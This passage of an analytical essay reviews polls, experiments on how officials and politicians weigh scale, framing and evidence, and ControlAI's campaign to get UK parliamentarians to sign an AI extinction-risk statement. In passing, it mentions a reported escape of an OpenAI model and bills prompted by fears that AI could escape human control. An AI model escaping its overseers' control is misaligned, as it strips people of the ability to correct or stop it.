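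A survey that was already under way on 8 September could better measure the effect of that week's news as a whole, if the pollster had scheduled interviews at random. People interviewed on 7 September would then resemble those interviewed on 10 September, apart from the news they had heard. Isolating the effect of the number would take a survey experiment, which is harder to run after the story has spread because many people in the control group will already know the number.

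### October and the midterm elections

Discontent with AI lasted at least into October. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that 64 percent thought so. In an Ipsos survey the following week, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good". Neither question was about extinction, though. Roser still relied on Quinnipiac's September poll for that subject when he gathered the best surveys in mid-November.

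Before the November midterm elections, voters mostly prioritized issues other than AI. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, reported that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 wanted the same for ending the war with Iran. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, health care and the war ranked highest in Gallup's survey. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an Associated Press survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

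On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That left only about 3 in 10 voters for all other issues, including AI.

AI did matter to voters as a local issue. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. This is compatible with AI's low rank, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. It is also weak evidence of concern about extinction, since people can object to a data centre over noise or electricity bills. Most voters who opposed having one in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

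## How legislators and officials respond to scale, stories and expert warnings

Politicians can pass a law on AI before most voters treat it as a priority, so advocates also take their warnings directly to legislators and officials. An experiment with American officials found little sign that they are better than the public at telling a big danger from an enormous one, even though they deal with large budgets and populations at work.

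### Officials and the number of people helped

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied 191 mostly senior US federal employees whose work involves evidence about public programmes. Each official read descriptions of six imaginary programmes, such as one providing care for people with Alzheimer's disease. Each description gave the number of people the programme would reach, what it would achieve and how long the effects would last. For each programme, the officials chose the highest cost at which they would fund it, from a list of amounts between under $1,000 and $1 billion. Different officials saw stronger or weaker versions of the same programme, and the strongest had up to 1,000 times the total benefit of the weakest.

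Toma and Bell measured the officials' sensitivity as an elasticity, which works like the exponent in Slovic's curve. With an elasticity of 1, officials would pay ten times as much for ten times the benefit. Their average was 0.33, so they would pay only about ten times as much for 1,000 times the benefit. For the number of people reached, the elasticity was 0.24. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* gives the example of a vaccination programme that could reach either 1,000 people or 100,000. At an elasticity of 0.24, officials would value the larger programme about three times as much as the smaller one.

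When 500 members of the public did the same task, their overall elasticity was 0.21. Their elasticity for the number of people reached was 0.32, slightly higher than the officials'. Both differences between the public and the officials could be due to chance, so the study is not good evidence that officials are more sensitive than the public to how many people are at stake.

Toma and Bell also tested two aids. One showed two versions of a programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible price into a yearly cost per person helped. The table shows how much more people would pay for 1,000 times the benefit, calculated from the elasticities.

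| How people saw the programmes | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10 times | 4 times |
| With the impact calculator | about 40 times | 14 times |
| Side by side | about 60 times | 25 times |
| Side by side, with the calculator | not tested | 65 times |

An official may reasonably decline to pay 1,000 times as much because her department lacks the money or because she values launching a new programme whatever its size. But neither reason explains why she would become more sensitive to the programme's scale when the same facts appear in a different layout. Toma and Bell conclude that part of the problem is that officials find it hard to turn several numbers into a price. Another possible explanation is that officials who see two versions of a programme that differ in only one respect can guess which difference the researchers care about.

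Both aids worked mainly by lowering what people would pay for weak programmes, and hardly changed how they valued the strongest. If the same happened with AI, a comparison might make officials less interested in small dangers without making them more worried about the largest one. The side-by-side layout helped officials see which programme was better more than it helped them judge how much better it was. Officials who had already used an aid were no more sensitive when they later judged a programme without one.

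The officials made quick decisions about imaginary spending, whereas in their real work they may study a proposal for months and discuss it with colleagues. On the other hand, the experiment made the benefits unusually easy to find and left out political pressure. Only 13 percent of invited officials took part, and many belonged to networks of government staff interested in evidence, so typical officials might be even less sensitive. None of the programmes concerned AI or mass death.

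### How politicians handle risk and evidence

Elected politicians might reason differently from civil servants. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel decision problems that psychologists have long used with the public. In the classic form of one problem, a disease outbreak will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A second wording presents the same choice as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die.

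*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. When the wording emphasised lives saved, 41 percent of politicians chose the gamble, and when it emphasised deaths, 80 percent did. Among citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 percent. The wording therefore influenced politicians at least as much as citizens. If this carries over to AI, a briefing that counts deaths may make politicians more willing to gamble to avoid those deaths. It's hard to predict which policy they would then support, because one politician might see pausing AI development as the gamble and another might see continuing it as the gamble.

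Sheffer and colleagues also report that politicians are more prone than citizens to the sunk-cost fallacy, which means spending more on a failing project because of what it has already cost. In their scenario, a loan programme had lost money, and 84 percent of politicians voted to put in another $100 million, compared with 71 percent of citizens. But officials in the scenario expected the extra money to recover the whole loss and pay for itself. Anyone who trusted that forecast had a sound reason to vote yes, so the result may show politicians' greater trust in officials rather than a stronger bias.

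The effect of warnings about AI also depends on whether policymakers change their minds when they see new evidence. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Before seeing any results, policymakers expected more from development programmes than researchers did and were more certain, although they said they knew the programmes less well. The participants (policymakers, researchers and people who run programmes) then saw results from real studies, and they changed their views more after good news than after bad. They also paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is.

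A warning about AI combines bad news with very wide uncertainty, which seems unpromising. The comparison is loose, though, because a disappointing result for an aid programme differs from a threat to everyone's life. The finding about uncertainty is probably more relevant, since a minister who hears that AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 percent may remember the figure and forget how much the researchers disagree.

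### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a late 2021 experiment on US state legislators who did not know they were taking part. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislators' offices, assigning each at random to one of six messages about AI. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. They also varied in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics. All of them invited the legislator to a webinar about AI. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to more information, registered for the webinar or attended it.

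Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent over the organisation's description alone, and stories increased it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories and expert information work equally well. Messages about ethics also did as well as those about competition.

These percentages are relative increases. If 3 percent of offices had responded to the plain description, a 34 percent increase would bring the figure to about 4 percent. A click is also a small response, and an assistant may have made it. The experiment tested what gets a legislator's office to look at AI, so it can't show what changes a vote.

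The stories were also far from catastrophic. Schiff and Schiff describe two of them in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The Williams story is a reasonable model for an advocate who wants to describe one person's experience. The experiment doesn't show whether "AI could kill everyone" would have attracted more clicks or led staff to delete the email.

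### Asking parliamentarians to sign the word "extinction"

The campaign group ControlAI has made the most systematic attempt to put the extinction claim to politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is García Martínez's account of leading its outreach to British parliamentarians. Between September 2024 and February 2026, she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. MPs accounted for 42 percent of the briefings, members of the House of Lords for 35 percent, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22 percent.

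ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a short public statement. The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, says that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, and asks Britain to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw an early version warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

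By 5 May the total was 125 signatories, 93 in the Westminster parliament and 32 in the other legislatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The post is by two members of a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, who declare this conflict of interest. It reports that about 48.5 percent of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, so even if each was with a different non-supporter, that rate would give only about 80 signatures. Perhaps a third or more of the signatories therefore signed by email or before their meeting began.

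The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win support from 246 parliamentarians, or about 45 a year. But Zero Hour wanted them to back a specific bill, which is a bigger commitment than supporting binding regulation in general. The comparison is better evidence that ControlAI campaigns efficiently than that its wording explains its speed.

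The signatures show that politicians will sign a statement that mentions extinction, so the early advice was wrong. But they don't show that mentioning extinction helped, since a milder statement might have attracted 200 signatures, or only 60 because it seemed less urgent. The statement also reports what experts have said about extinction without asking parliamentarians to agree, so someone who doubted the danger but wanted regulation could sign it honestly. It gives no death toll, so it is evidence about totality framing, not about large numbers.

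### Bills, letters and other reasons to act

Some politicians have since gone further than the statement. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported on 8 September that bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI, amid growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

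To judge whether calling for a ban reduces support, it is fairer to compare the 70 names on the letter with the 93 signatories at Westminster than with the 125 on ControlAI's statement, though the lists may contain different people. The letter's timing also makes it hard to tell why people signed. An Anthropic insider's warning of human extinction had been in the news that week, and the headline of International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) mentioned it together with the letter. Some parliamentarians may have signed because of the warning, though others had probably decided long before.

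Politicians who use the language of extinction often give other reasons for acting. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns with ControlAI, said in an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) that companies were racing towards something they admit could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models" and called for investment in British AI. A colleague could join her campaign because of that reliance alone. Berger also mentioned the escape of the OpenAI model, which gave politicians a real event to respond to.

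People who don't expect extinction can also support a legislative proposal on AI. In March 2026, a group of MPs that included Sobel proposed letting the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the proposal. According to lgonza's post, the proposal defined an emergency as a situation likely to cause large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life, so an MP worried only about cyberattacks could vote for it.

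García Martínez names several other influences on the politicians she met. After the first 40 or 50 had signed, colleagues began introducing one another to the campaign, and more constituents wrote to their MPs. Sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were adequate. The politicians who accepted a meeting may also have been more interested in AI than those who ignored the invitation.

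### What an experiment on briefings would need

Random assignment could separate the effect of a briefing from these other influences, and the political scientist Adam Zelizer has used it with legislators. He met about 75 members of a southern US state legislature and randomly chose who would receive information about particular bills. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that his briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills, and that colleagues who shared an office with them also changed their behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that a well-informed visitor can influence what legislators do, but it didn't compare different ways of describing a danger.

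ControlAI could test its wording by mentioning extinction in a randomly chosen half of its briefings and only "severe harm" in the other half. With 160 briefings and about half of the politicians signing, the two groups' rates would have to differ by about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the test could easily miss a smaller but still useful difference. Conversations between politicians would make a difference even harder to detect, because an MP who heard the milder version might then hear about extinction from a colleague. An email experiment as large as the one by Schiff and Schiff could detect much smaller differences, but only in whether offices respond.

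ControlAI might also object in principle. García Martínez advises advocates never to change their message to please a particular politician, because doing so destroys trust. An experiment could follow this advice if both versions of the message were true and everyone eventually heard the full argument.

### Showing options side by side

Unlike a public campaign, a briefing lets the speaker control what the danger is compared with. An official choosing between policies can be shown them side by side. In Toma and Bell's larger public sample, the side-by-side layout clearly increased sensitivity to the number of people reached, while the calculator alone did not. A comparison is therefore the better choice when an official needs to grasp how many people are at stake.

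Suppose an adviser wants to compare two safeguards against epidemics started with the help of AI. All the figures are invented.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the epidemic it guards against | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Yearly chance without the safeguard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly chance with the safeguard | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented each year | 5,000 | 50,000 |
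| Yearly cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost per expected death prevented | $20,000 | $2,000 |

An official who read only about safeguard B might dismiss it because the epidemic is so unlikely, or approve it because a billion deaths sounds terrible. If she sees both columns, she can tell that B would prevent ten times as many expected deaths for the same money. The last row serves the same purpose as the impact calculator, and the two aids worked best together in the public sample. Officials did not carry the benefit over to later decisions, so the adviser should put the table in the document they will use when they decide, instead of relying on them to remember an earlier presentation.

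The table also gives the official something to do, unlike a warning alone. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical steps earlier in her briefings.

A neat table can make a guess look like a measurement. If the chance of the larger epidemic without safeguard B were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the safeguard still halved it, the two safeguards would be equally good value. There is no record of past AI-assisted epidemics to show which figure is right. Toma and Bell warn that people give extra weight to whatever a layout makes easy to compare, and the participants in Vivalt and Coville's experiments paid little attention to ranges of uncertainty. An adviser who writes "1 in 10,000, but possibly far lower" in a footnote should therefore expect officials to overlook it. She could instead add a third column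 showing safeguard B with the lower estimate, so that officials can see its advantage disappear.
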